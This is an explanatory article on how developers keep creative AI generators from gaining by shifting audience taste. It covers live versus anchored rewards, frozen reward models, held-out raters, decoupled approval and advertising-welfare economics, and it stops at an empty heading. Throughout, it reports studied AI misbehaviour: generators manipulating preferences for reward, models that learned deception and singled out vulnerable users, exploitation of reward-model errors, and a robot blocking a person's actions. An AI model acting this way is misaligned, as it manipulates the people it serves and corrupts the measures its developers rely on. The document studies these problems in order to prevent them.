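# Anchoring creative rewards: frozen preference models, unexposed raters, critic panels and penalties on taste change

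## How a generator can gain by changing its audience's taste

Anchoring a creative reward means scoring an AI system's works by a judgment that the works cannot change. The systems concerned are generators, which are AI models that produce text, images, music or video and learn from a score, called a reward, for each work. The easiest source of that score is the audience, because a company can log millions of responses, such as whether people click, replay, buy or leave, and train on them. But what people like depends partly on what they have already seen and heard, and a popular generator supplies much of that. Its score can rise because its works get better by people's existing standards or because those standards shift to favour its works.

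Developers have several ways to keep a generator from gaining by changing its audience's taste. They can base the score on tastes they recorded before the generator appeared, on a scoring model they leave unchanged, on raters who have never encountered the generator's works, or on expert critics. They can also keep the audience's score and subtract a penalty for taste change. All of these methods have drawbacks, most often that the score can't follow an audience whose tastes would have changed anyway. Much of the theory comes from work on recommender systems, which choose existing items to show a person. A generator creates new items, so applying those results to it is an inference, though a reasonable one where the mechanism is simply that people grow fond of what they encounter.

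### How a reward trains a generator

A generator first learns by imitating a large collection of human work. Developers then often add reinforcement learning. The model produces several candidate works for the same request, each candidate receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make works like the high scorers more often. The procedure uses only the scores, regardless of why a work scored well.

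Asking a person to score every candidate would take far too long, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the score a person would give. For example, *DRAGON* (2025) trained a predictor on people's ratings of AI-made music from 1 to 5, then used the predictor's output as the reward for a music generator.

Many developers collect comparisons instead of ratings. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta trains the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators see two replies and pick the more engaging one. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and turns a pair of scores into a prediction of the annotator's choice:

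P(first reply wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

When two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers the first is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to 73%, and a lead of two raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the annotators' choices. Meta then deploys the new chat model, logs conversations, collects fresh comparisons and starts again. It went through 15 versions this way, and in seven-day tests the best of them raised one measure of engagement by 8.8% and another by 19.4%. Nie and colleagues also modelled users' behaviour, such as whether a person continues the conversation within ten minutes. They found these signals noisy and gave them a supporting role, and they call their use in reinforcement learning an open question.

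Others have gone further. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation as Generation*, report on a system that makes personalized advertising videos for Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. Its reward has this form:

R = R_feedback − λ₁ · max(0, τ₁ − R_alignment) − λ₂ · max(0, τ₂ − R_quality)

The first term combines real clicks, likes, saves and purchases with predictions of engagement from the platform's ranking models. The other two terms penalize a video that falls below a threshold τ for quality or for match to the viewer's interests, but don't reward it for exceeding the threshold. Another model infers those interests from viewers' recent behaviour, and Kuaishou retrains it continuously, so what counts as a match also changes with the audience. The full system earned 1.87% more advertising revenue than a strong recommender without generated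 videos. Cheng and colleagues report revenue and video quality, but not whether viewers' tastes changed.

A live reward is a score based on the audience's response at the time, after the works have reached it. Kuaishou's reward is almost entirely live, and Meta's is partly live.

### Three songs over ten rounds

Suppose a generator releases one song in each of ten rounds, choosing among three kinds, A, B and C. The numbers are how much the audience values a song of each kind.

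| Situation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| After two consecutive rounds of B, for good | 3 | 9 | 2 |
| From round 6, if nobody has pushed B | 6 | 4 | 9 |

The first row shows the audience's initial tastes. The last row shows natural taste change, which would have happened without the generator as human musicians led the audience to like C. The second row shows the generator's effect. By round 10, an audience that has heard only B values B at 9 and C at 2. Without the generator, it would have valued B at 4 and C at 9. The induced taste shift is this difference between people's actual tastes and the tastes they would have had.

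Suppose the generator is trained on live reward. If it always releases what the audience currently rates highest, which is A for five rounds and C for the next five, it earns 5 × 6 + 5 × 9 = 75. If it releases B every time, it earns 2 × 4 + 8 × 9 = 80, and no other schedule does better. Releasing B instead of A loses two points in each of the first two rounds, then gains three points in each of rounds 3, 4 and 5. From round 6, both schedules earn 9 per round.

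By the tastes the audience would have had without the generator, ten rounds of B are worth 40, against 75 for A followed by C. Whether 40 is the right figure is debatable, since from round 3 the listeners do enjoy B at 9 a round and would say so. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that the same numbers can describe very different situations, and that in some of them the influence looks welcome. If B were a demanding style that listeners start to enjoy on the third hearing, many people would accept 80 as the right figure. Live reward favors changing the listeners' taste in either case.

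Carroll and colleagues explain the general reason with a formal model in which a person's preferences change over time and an AI system can influence them. Live reward, which they call real-time reward, scores each moment by the person's tastes at that moment. Earlier works affect later tastes, and later tastes set later scores, so the system can raise its total by changing the audience's taste. In their example, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. The first exposure scores −100 because Bob dislikes it. Once he has become a believer, each further exposure scores +100, so over any horizon longer than two steps the best policy is always to expose him.

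They also prove that when taste has two possible states and can change in only one direction, making the change is optimal over a long enough horizon if the long-run average reward after it exceeds the best average available without it. The three songs are a milder case, because both paths end at 9 a round. B does better only because it gets there in round 3 instead of round 6.

A short horizon can remove the incentive to change the audience's taste. Over three rounds, the generator earns 18 from A and 17 from B, but over four rounds it earns 24 from A and 26 from B. A short horizon doesn't solve the problem in general, though, and Carroll and colleagues use clickbait to show why. A misleading headline gets a click today but reduces trust later, so a system that optimizes only today's reward will always choose it, while one with a longer horizon would learn to avoid it.

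### Incentive, effect and error

The incentive to shift taste, the shift itself, and the exploitation of a judge's mistakes can each occur without the others, though discussions of this problem often conflate them. A remedy for one can leave the others in place.

According to Carroll and colleagues, a reward creates an incentive for influence when every best policy under that reward moves people's tastes off their natural path. Live reward does this in the three-song example, where the best schedule is B throughout, but a given generator may not find that schedule. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes an incentive that is only present from one that the training method reveals to the learner, and both from one the learner acts on. Its simplest test asks a learner to predict two random numbers centred on zero. The intended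 answer is zero for both, but guessing above 0.5 for one makes the other stop varying in the next round, so it becomes easier to predict. Under ordinary training, learners mostly did not exploit this. They often did when the researchers added an outer loop, which trains several learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best, although the measure of performance had not changed. In a simulated news recommender, the same outer loop made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further.

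These were toy environments with no generator. Still, a company that releases successive versions of a generator and keeps whichever one holds people's attention longest is running a similar outer loop, even if each version trains only on single responses.

Taste can also shift when nobody gains by it. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) represents a person's tastes and an item's features as vectors of length one, p and q. The person's liking for the item is p·q, which runs from −1 to 1. After each encounter, p becomes p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length one, where η sets how impressionable the person is. Tastes therefore move towards liked items and away from disliked ones. With η at 0.5, a liking of 0.5 rises to 0.65 after one encounter with the item, 0.89 after three and 0.97 after five.

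In this model, a recommender can easily get high ratings by finding something the person mildly likes and repeating it. But tastes can shift even when the recommender isn't optimizing for ratings. Dean and Morgenstern cite a proof by Hązła and colleagues that if everyone is shown the same randomly chosen items, the population almost surely drifts to two opposite poles in the long run. All this rests on an assumed rule about how people respond, and Dean and Morgenstern note evidence of the opposite tendency, boredom with too much of the same thing.

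If an anchored reward ignores the current audience, the generator no longer gains directly from changing that audience's taste. It may still change that taste through the volume of its output alone. Krueger and colleagues also distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the former, because people should stay free to change their minds for good reasons.

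A generator can also gain by exploiting a judge's errors without changing the judge's taste. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to win it by manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. Approval rose but no longer tracked what it was supposed to. In the song example, a generator might put a famous singer's name on a B track and get clicks worth 9 from listeners who still value B at 4.

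A rough way to tell whether listeners were fooled or their taste has shifted is to correct the mistake and ask them again. Listeners fooled by the false name go back to 4, while those whose taste has shifted stay at 9. Reward models make errors too. Several image reward models, for example, mark down sad or angry faces even when the request asked for them. Freezing such a model stops the audience from moving the score but doesn't remove the model's errors.

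### The worry for creative work

*Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest statement of this worry for the arts. It argues that training image generators towards one general standard of beauty narrows artistic expression. Guo and colleagues call the result reversed alignment, meaning that the user adapts to the model. Their conference poster describes two loops. In the private loop, between one user and one model, someone asks for blur, decay or grief, gets a glossy picture instead, concludes that good output is glossy, and adjusts. In the public loop, polished pictures fill everyone's feeds, audiences come to treat the narrow style as normal, and the preferences that developers next collect go into the next model. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) describes a similar loop for culture at large, in which users' choices train the models and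 the models shape later preferences.

Guo and colleagues argue for the two loops but do not measure them. They test how generators and reward models treat requests for dark, distorted or sorrowful pictures. The results are evidence for the first link, that training on general preferences pushes output towards a narrow style. For the second link, that people's tastes then follow, Guo and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism but no data on audiences over time.

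Both loops can occur even if the generator gains nothing from the shift in taste. In the public loop, the reward model may stay fixed while the pictures spread. Developers close the loop when they ask people who have been seeing those pictures what they like. In the song example, a developer polls listeners after round 2, finds that they value B at 9, and trains the next generator accordingly.

### What makes an anchor

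An anchor is a source of reward chosen so that the generator's released works cannot change it. Designing one means deciding whose judgments count, when the judges gave them, and whether the judges had been exposed to the generator's works, meaning they had already encountered them.

| Source of reward | Whose judgment | When | Judges' exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live reward (no anchor) | The audience | After each release | Grows with each release |
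| Initial tastes | The audience | Before the first release | None |
| Frozen reward model | Raters, often paid | Once, before training | None to the works in training; perhaps some to earlier versions |
| Rotating panel of unexposed raters | Members of the public | Repeatedly | None, by selection |
| Panel of critics | Experts | Once or repeatedly | Varies, unless someone screens for it |

The date of a judgment and the rater's prior exposure are separate choices. If two listeners rate the same B song on the same day in round 3, the one who heard the first two rounds values it at 9 and the one who heard neither values it at 4. An old judgment can also be contaminated if the raters spent the previous year exposed to the output of an earlier version of the generator.

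The penalty on taste change has no row because it doesn't change the judge. It keeps the live reward and subtracts an estimate of how much the generator has shifted the audience's taste. That estimate requires working out what the audience would have liked if the generator had never existed.

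## Rewarding against tastes measured before exposure

One way to keep a generator from gaining by changing its audience's taste is to record that taste before the first release and score every later work against the record. The generator can't change answers people have already given. Economists debated a version of this idea in the 1970s, when they asked whether to judge advertising by people's tastes before or after it. Carroll and colleagues give the most careful treatment of the method for AI systems, and conclude that it removes one incentive to influence people but leaves others in place.

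### A model in which tastes can move

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learner's task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of the situations the learner can face, the actions open to it, the way each action changes the situation, and one fixed rule that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed rule with a family of rules, one for each set of tastes a person might have. They call the result a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, and it has five parts:

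- S, the possible situations, such as which songs are already out.
- Θ, the possible tastes of the audience. A single set of tastes is θ.
- A, the possible actions, such as releasing a song of kind A, B or C.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that situation s and tastes θ become s′ and θ′ after action a.
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person with tastes θ gives to that step.

Actions can influence the audience through T, which lets them change θ as well as s. Because R depends on θ, the same release can score differently as θ changes. In the three-song example, a B song scores 4 by the audience's initial tastes and 9 by the tastes it has after two rounds of B. Carroll and colleagues call θ a cognitive state. It includes beliefs, emotions and passing appetites as well as tastes, because the usual methods for learning rewards from people's answers can't separate these from preferences.

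An ordinary MDP has a best way of acting, but a DR-MDP may have none that is best by all the tastes a person could come to have. Carroll and colleagues call this normative ambiguity. The song example is ambiguous in this sense. The initial tastes favour A in every round, the tastes after two rounds of B favour B, and the tastes that human musicians would have led people to by round 6 favour C. Someone has to decide which tastes to score by. Carroll and colleagues prove that this decision turns the DR-MDP back into an ordinary MDP, but the mathematics doesn't determine which tastes to choose.

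Live reward and the anchored alternative, which Carroll and colleagues call the initial-reward objective, differ in one subscript:

Live reward: Σₜ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Initial reward: Σₜ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Both add up the scores of all the steps, but initial reward scores every step by θ₀, the tastes people had at the start. For the songs, the choice of tastes changes the totals like this:

| Tastes that do the scoring | A ten times | B ten times | A five times, then C five times |
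|---|---|---|---|
| Initial tastes, in every round | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Tastes after two rounds of B, in every round | 30 | 90 | 25 |
| Tastes at the time (live reward) | 60 | 80 | 75 |
| Tastes the audience would have had without the generator | 60 | 40 | 75 |

Under live reward, the generator gives up reward in the first two rounds of B to earn more later. Under initial reward, a B song scores 4 in round 10 whatever people have heard in the meantime, so releasing B early doesn't raise later scores. The generator releases A ten times, which gives the audience a total of 60. The audience could have had 75, because from round 6 they would have enjoyed C at 9 instead of A at 6. The outdated reward therefore loses a fifth of the available value, even though nobody has tampered with anything.

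Initial reward removes only what Carroll and colleagues call the direct incentive. Tastes can still change as a side effect. Their example is a system rewarded purely for acting at random. In some settings its behaviour will reliably change people's tastes, although its objective doesn't refer to them. Similarly, ten rounds of A might make listeners devoted to A or sick of it, and initial reward would neither encourage the change nor penalise it.

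### Lock-in

A system trained on old tastes can go stale and merely serve people what they used to like. Lock-in is worse, because the system holds people to preferences they would otherwise have dropped. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose developers learn a reward from a patient, Charlie, and then train the chatbot to maximize it over long simulated conversations. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

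They also return to Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. If the developers record his tastes while he is still sceptical, the best policy is to leave him alone. If they record them after he has become a believer, the best policy is to keep feeding him conspiracy theories and to convert him again if he drifts away. Asking Bob again later may not help, since he will repeat the beliefs the system has kept him in.

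The clearest case of a system obstructing someone comes from a cooking game in which a robot and a person make soup together. The person likes delivering plates and has no interest in carrying onions. Doing a task makes a person like it more. When she passes the onions, she could carry one back with little extra effort, which would also help the team's score. But she would then start to enjoy onion work and deliver fewer plates. Because the robot is rewarded according to her initial tastes, which favor plates, its best move is to block her from depositing the onion.

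Whether a music generator has a similar incentive depends on how it is scored. If the developer scores each song on its own, A earns 6 whether or not listeners have discovered C, and the generator gains nothing by keeping C from them. If the developer multiplies the score by the number of plays, the generator loses points when listeners leave for C, so it has a reason to keep them, perhaps by releasing so many A songs that they never hear C. An anchor on taste therefore needs a score that doesn't depend on what the audience does afterward. Most commercial measures of success don't meet this condition, because they measure what the audience does.

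### Influence away from the initial tastes

A system rewarded by someone's initial tastes may change those tastes rather than preserve them. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek has one great ambition, which is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he does become a poet, he will hate it. His initial tastes give the highest score to a life of poetry, so an assistant that maximizes them pushes him to become a poet, and he then wants to stop being one. This change in his tastes doesn't increase the assistant's reward and is only a side effect of his becoming a poet.

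In their other example, the assistant changes a man's taste to satisfy his original one. He drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. The assistant makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. He now drinks the two units he originally wanted, but he worries because he is falling short of his new target. Carroll and colleagues admit that this example is implausible, but it isolates the mechanism, which is that people often have to change to get what they originally wanted.

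The nearest equivalent for a generator is an audience that reports aspirations. Suppose readers say in a survey that they would most like long, difficult novels. A generator trained on that answer writes them, and some readers learn that they don't enjoy the result. Asking people what they enjoyed last month causes less of this problem than asking what they wish they enjoyed, but it misses whatever is valuable in the aspiration.

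### Satisfaction with no floor

Once Derek is a poet, each further step scores −10 by his current tastes. The assistant keeps encouraging him, so the total falls by 10 with each step. Carroll and colleagues point out that one can build examples with any number in place of −10, so maximizing initial reward can be arbitrarily bad as measured by live reward.

Clickbait is a more everyday example. Initial reward doesn't account for the trust lost when a headline misleads, so the policy that maximizes it is to show clickbait forever. Similarly, a song with a gimmick that delights people on first hearing and annoys them by the fifth would score well in a survey where each person heard it once.

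Live reward is a questionable measure here, given how easily a system can raise it by changing people. Derek could also say that he knew poetry might make him miserable and wanted it anyway. Parfit discussed a similar position, the present-aim theory, on which it is rational to act on one's present aims without giving special weight to future ones. Carroll and colleagues mark the poet's outcome as undesirable but say that such labels are their own judgment. Their case rests on the weaker claim that it seems wrong to lead a person into constant unhappiness for a goal that person no longer has. That claim is hard to dispute when the person can object and the system isn't built to take objections into account.

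### Advertising, before and after

Economists met the same choice when they asked whether advertising is good for consumers. Bagwell (2003), in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising*, describes three views of why people respond to it. On the persuasive view, advertising changes their tastes. On the informative view, it tells them what exists and what it costs. On the complementary view, tastes stay fixed, but people value an advertised product more, for instance because owning it carries prestige. The persuasive view, which dominated the first half of the twentieth century, makes it hard to measure whether consumers gain or lose, because if their tastes differ before and after advertising, there is no single scale on which to compare the two.

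Dixit and Norman (1978), in *Advertising and Welfare*, dealt with changing tastes by holding one set constant, and they argued that the answer is the same whether those tastes come from before or after the advertising. Goddard (1996), in *Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, explains that their measure was the rise in price times the quantity people bought, either before or after the advertising.

In an invented example, a record company sells 100 copies of a song at $10, and each copy costs it $4. Advertising then makes people keener, and it sells 110 copies at $11. Its profit before paying for the advertising rises from $600 to $770, so it will spend up to $170 on the campaign. Listeners lose about $100 by their new tastes, because the original 100 copies cost them a dollar more each and the ten extra copies are worth roughly what they pay for them. By their old tastes they lose about $110,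 because the extra copies are worth about a dollar less than the new price. Society as a whole therefore gains only if the campaign costs less than about $60 by the old tastes or $70 by the new. If it costs between about $70 and $170, the company will advertise even though society is worse off by both the old and the new tastes.

Dixit and Norman's general result was that a small amount of advertising is socially desirable only if it is profitable for the firm, but can be profitable without being desirable, and that markets produce too much of it. They had circulated the argument as a working paper (Dixit and Norman, 1976). They work through monopoly, oligopoly and monopolistic competition, and the case that advertising is excessive gets stronger at each stage.

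Three objections followed, and each bears on creative works. Alston, Chalfant and Piggott (1997), in a paper also called *Advertising and Consumer Welfare*, note an unsatisfying feature of the method. Once tastes are held constant, advertising can affect consumers only through the price, so if the price goes up, consumers must lose. That is also why the choice of tastes mattered so little to Dixit and Norman. The songs have no price, so the choice of tastes decides which does better. Ten rounds of A beat ten rounds of B by 60 to 40 on the initial tastes and lose by 30 to 90 on the tastes that B creates. The two standards disagree in the interesting cases, so nobody can settle the case of a generator by showing that they agree.

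Fisher and McGowan (1979) raised the second objection in a comment on *Advertising and Welfare*. According to Alston and colleagues, they complained that Dixit and Norman had left out whatever people get from the advertising itself. Dixit and Norman (1979) replied that the real issue was whether people have preferences about advertising or whether it only shifts their preferences among goods. They suspected that some economists would choose the first answer once they saw what the second implied. Becker and Murphy later argued for treating advertising as a good in its own right, which allows ordinary measures of welfare to apply again.

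A music company could make the same move by saying that listeners always had one stable taste, which includes liking B songs once they are familiar, and that the first two rounds only made them familiar. Then no taste has changed, and ten rounds of B really are worth 80. Carroll and colleagues examine this move in their own terms, by putting θ into the situation and using a single reward function for everything. On the most straightforward reading, each moment is then scored by the tastes of that moment, which is the same as live reward. Any change in taste can be redescribed this way, so the redescription isn't evidence that a particular change was harmless.

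Shapiro (1980), in a comment on *Advertising and Welfare*, showed that the result fails with more than one consumer. Suppose there is one concert ticket, which Ana values at $50 and Ben at $40, so Ana buys it. Advertising then raises Ben's value to $80 but doesn't change Ana's, so the ticket goes to Ben. That is a gain by the new tastes, but Dixit and Norman's calculation omits it because it assumes that the goods were already in the right hands. An anchor based on the audience's average initial taste has the same problem. If two rounds of B turn a tenth of listeners into devoted fans and leave the rest bored, the best outcome may be to send B only to the fans, but an average taken before the first release can't identify them.

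### Surveys and held-out users

The simplest way to measure tastes before exposure is a baseline survey. Before the first release, the developer asks a sample of the future audience to rate works or choose between pairs of them, trains a reward model on the answers, and uses that model from then on. Nothing the generator produces later can affect those answers. Respondents must not have seen work from earlier versions of the generator, though, and a company training its sixth version has to make a special effort to find such people. The method also works only if the answers reflect lasting tastes, and a survey about sad songs may give different results in December and June. Carroll and colleagues observe that reward learning picks up whatever is influencing people when they answer, including temptation, satiety and mistaken beliefs.

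A developer can instead keep a random group of users away from the generator, show them only works from other sources, and keep recording what they like. A model trained on their responses then scores the generator's works. Unlike a survey, this method tracks natural taste change. In the song example, the held-out listeners would move to C in round 6 along with everyone else, and a generator that served their tastes would reach 75. Carroll and colleagues list scoring by the tastes people would have had without the generator as a separate objective, and using held-out users is one attempt to observe those tastes instead of estimating them.

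The method works only while the held-out listeners stay free of the generator's influence. Their tastes shift too if they hear B songs at a friend's house, or if human musicians start copying a style that the generator made popular. The more successful the generator, the sooner this happens. A small trial in one city could keep a clean comparison group for a long time, but a worldwide hit probably could not. The developer also can't ask held-out listeners to rate the generator's own works without exposing them, so a model must predict those ratings from the listeners' responses to other works.

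### Scoring works that nobody hears

Another approach changes which works earn a reward. Stuart Armstrong proposed it for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle that predicts a bank failure can cause one, because people read the prediction and withdraw their money. In Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, a random event occasionally erases the answer before anyone reads it. The oracle earns a reward only on those occasions, based on how well the erased answer matches what then happens. It therefore does best by giving the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it, and it gains nothing from a prediction that comes true because people read it.

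A developer can apply this to a song generator by withholding a random tenth of its songs from release and computing the reward only on those. The developer should make the random choice after each song is finished, so that the generator can't make one kind of song for the judges and another for the public. The drawbacks are losing a tenth of the releases and getting feedback more slowly.

The analogy with oracles weakens here because a withheld song can be scored only by a listener, whereas an oracle's prediction can be checked against events. Suppose the judges come from the current audience and training maximizes the total over all ten rounds. The generator can then release B songs to build up a taste for them, which raises the score when a withheld B song reaches the judges. With one song in ten withheld, ten rounds of B average just under 8 points per judged song and A followed by C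 averages 7.5, so B still scores higher, as it does under live reward. Withholding removes the incentive to change tastes only if the judges haven't heard the released songs, or if training credits each song with only its own score. In the second case, the audience's tastes may still drift, and the judges' tastes with them.

Decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020 for systems able to tamper with their own feedback, separates the work people judge from the work they receive. For each request the generator produces two works independently. One goes out, and people judge the other. Suppose the generator learns to end its songs with a charming plea for five stars, which puts listeners in a generous mood and adds two points to whatever they rate next. If they rate the song they have just heard, the plea earns those two points and training makes it more common. Under decoupled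 approval the two points land on a separate song. They are as likely to land on a song without a plea as on any other, so on average training doesn't favour pleas at all:

observed score = true score of the judged song + effect of the released song

The last term is independent of which song the listeners judge, so it cancels out over many updates. A lasting shift in taste breaks this independence, because its effect does depend on the judged song. After hearing two released B songs, listeners rate a B song 9 instead of 4 and an A song 3 instead of 6. A generator that mostly releases B songs will also mostly submit B songs for judgment, and those will score well. No release gets credit for having shifted taste, so the generator has no incentive to shift it, but training still follows the shifted taste. Decoupled approval is a good defence against flattery and tricks played on the judge, but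 to defend against taste change it needs judges who haven't already been exposed to the generator's releases.

### How steady the answers are

All four methods treat a person's answer as a measurement of something reasonably stable. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues tested this in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) by asking people the same questions repeatedly. The questions were about kidney transplants, not art. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, given eight facts about each, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, expected years of life gained and past violent crimes.

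Each session contained 60 such choices. Six came up twice in every session, with the patients and the facts in a new random order each time so that participants wouldn't recognize them. Some of the six were easy, with seven facts favouring one patient and one favouring the other. In the hardest, four facts favoured each patient. Sessions were about two days apart on average, and the study ran for up to two weeks. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, and the results are based on those 404.

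On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated question 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the question was harder. People were less consistent if they weighed more facts, and slightly less consistent if they took longer. Keswani and colleagues therefore doubt that the changes are pure noise.

They also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often the models agreed on 10,000 new comparisons. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). They then split participants at the median on both kinds of stability. This gave 147 people who were stable in both their answers and their models, 153 who were unstable in both, and about 50 in each mixed group. The stable people tended to rely increasingly on the fact they cared about most, while the unstable ones kept using many facts and changing how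 much each mattered.

Keswani and colleagues then tested how well a model trained on someone's past answers predicts their later ones, which is what matters for an anchor. For models trained on one person's data, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable in both respects than for those stable in both. A single language model trained on everyone's pooled answers had a gap of only 5 points, but it did worse for every group than the individual models did. The study also trained models on one session and tested them on the sessions after it. For the unstable group, errors grew with the number of questions since training in three of four cases, and the fourth narrowly missed statistical significance. The increase was smaller for other participants.

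Averaging over many listeners limits the harm from noise of this size. If 90% of listeners prefer one song to another and each gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, the survey will show 74% in favour. In the formula that converts a score gap into a predicted choice, the gap shrinks from 2.2 points to about 1. The ranking stays the same, but a strong preference looks mild. Personalized anchors are more vulnerable to noise, as the error rates above suggest, because they don't average over many people.

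The harm is greater when a developer uses surveys to detect taste change. If someone departs at random from their usual answer 20% of the time, their answers to the same question asked twice will disagree 32% of the time, even if they never see a generator's output. A developer who surveys people once before release and once after could easily mistake this disagreement for the generator's influence. Two baseline surveys, a week or so apart, would show how much disagreement to expect.

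Keswani and colleagues note that their study covered days, not years, and used imaginary patients and lay participants. It is unclear how far the results carry over to art. Choosing between two patients is an unfamiliar task with real trade-offs, and people may know their own taste in music far better. But less is at stake in a song, and people feel less obliged to be consistent about it. The finding that a one-time record of preferences loses accuracy even over days for some people is more likely to transfer than any of the study's numbers.

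Their data also don't show why a given person changed. Someone who comes to rely on a single fact may be tired, which would make the earlier answers better, or may have worked out what they think, which would make the later ones better. The choices look the same in both cases. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers will also have to ask people for their reasons, but their own results suggest some caution about this. The most consistent participants used few facts to decide but reported using many, so their stated criteria fitted their choices worst, although this difference was only borderline significant.

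### Tastes for works that don't exist yet

The DR-MDP defines a score under the initial tastes for every possible step, including releases nobody has imagined. Real people can't rate everything in advance, but they don't need to when the new work is of a kind they know, since their ratings of a hundred ballads are decent evidence about the next one. For a new kind of work, there are no such ratings to rely on. In the song example, C gets a 2 in the baseline survey, which could mean that listeners know the style and dislike it, or that they have never heard anything like it and are guessing. The survey doesn't distinguish these two cases, though they call for different treatment.

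The developer could first play people some sketches of the new style. That improves the answers, but it also starts to change the taste being measured. Listeners who need two rounds of B before they value it at 9 will rate it 4 after one sketch and 9 after several. Neither rating is their true initial taste in any deep sense. Keswani and colleagues cite psychological work according to which people partly construct their preferences while choosing. If that holds for art, some of the tastes that a baseline survey is supposed to record form during the survey.

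Some philosophers think the difficulty goes beyond measurement. Carroll and colleagues cite L. A. Paul and Agnes Callard, who argue that people have no rational basis for decisions that will change who they are. Richard Pettigrew disagrees, and proposes that a person weigh the tastes of the selves they might become, which would give researchers something to ask about in a survey. Carroll and colleagues find the proposal promising but doubt that anyone can say where the weights should come from, especially if people revise them at every decision.

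People can, however, say in advance how they want their tastes to change. Someone who has never heard C may still know that they want music to surprise them, or that they don't want a company to train them into a habit. Economists and philosophers call these second-order preferences. Carroll and colleagues list as a limitation that the DR-MDP can express them only indirectly, and suggest letting reward functions score the change from one set of tastes to another. These preferences stay accurate longer than a rating of a particular song, but they are too coarse to train on, because a wish for surprise doesn't determine which of two surprising songs is better. So a record of initial tastes suits a generator that makes more of what people already know, such as background music or product photographs, but gives much less guidance to one meant to make something new.

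## Training against a frozen reward model

Developers usually use a record of initial tastes to fit a reward model, then train the generator against it. If they fit the reward model once and leave it unchanged, later shifts in the audience's taste can't affect it. Image generators have been trained this way for years, for reasons largely unrelated to protecting taste, so the problems are well documented. The generator can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, and the people who supplied the judgments decide what counts as good for as long as the model stays in use.

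### From comparisons to a score

Developers start by collecting comparisons. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a reward model of the same name, built from 1.17 million comparisons. The model takes a picture and the text request behind it, called a prompt, and returns a number that usually falls between 0 and 15. Annotators saw two pictures made for the same prompt and chose one for its looks, its match with the prompt and its overall coherence. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, except for pairs from the image generator Midjourney, whose users had already picked a favourite.

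The next step is to find scores that explain the choices. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It is the same formula that Meta uses for its chat characters, here in its original form:

P(first picture wins) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

Suppose the model scores two pictures of a harbour at dawn at 1.2 and 0.4. The gap of 0.8 corresponds to a predicted 69% chance that an annotator picks the first. If the annotator picks it, training widens the gap a little. If the annotator picks the second, training lowers the first score and raises the second, each by 0.69 times the step size. With a step size of 0.5, the scores become 0.855 and 0.745, and the predicted chance falls to 53%.

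In practice a neural network produces the scores, so each training correction adjusts the network's weights and also changes the scores of similar pictures. This lets the model score pictures nobody has rated, but it also spreads a quirk in a few thousand judgments to pictures that resemble the ones judged.

Only the gap between two scores matters, since adding 5 to both doesn't change the prediction. Annotators compare pictures made for the same prompt, so their choices don't show whether a picture of a harbour that scores 7 is better than a portrait that scores 6. Ma and colleagues also let the network output a bell curve for each picture instead of a single score, so that it can treat a close call as uncertain.

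The developer then freezes the network and trains the generator on its score. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the usual objective:

average frozen score − λ × (KL divergence from the starting generator)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained generator has moved from its starting version. It is zero if the two produce every work with the same probability, and it grows as the trained generator concentrates on works that the starting version would rarely have made. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty for that movement.

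### A target that stays still

In the three-song example, a frozen model still scores B at 4 after listeners come to value it at 9, so the generator gains nothing by promoting B. A company can still reintroduce live reward if it trains several generators against frozen models and keeps whichever holds its audience longest. Krueger and colleagues studied this outer loop.

Even if the company avoids that, the frozen model still makes mistakes. Suppose the generator proposes ten songs, and the model correctly scores nine of them between 3 and 6. The tenth should score 3, but it opens with a kind of guitar riff that the model overrates by four points, because the best-liked songs in its training data happened to have one. The tenth song gets the highest score, a 7, so training makes such riffs more common, and the model keeps overrating them by four points. Real listeners would tire of the riffs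 and stop playing the songs, so a live reward would fall. Freezing the model removes that correction along with the incentive to change people's taste.

Wang and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Early in training, a higher score usually means a better work. Later, the generator produces kinds of work that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the reward model's scores are least reliable.

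### Overoptimization

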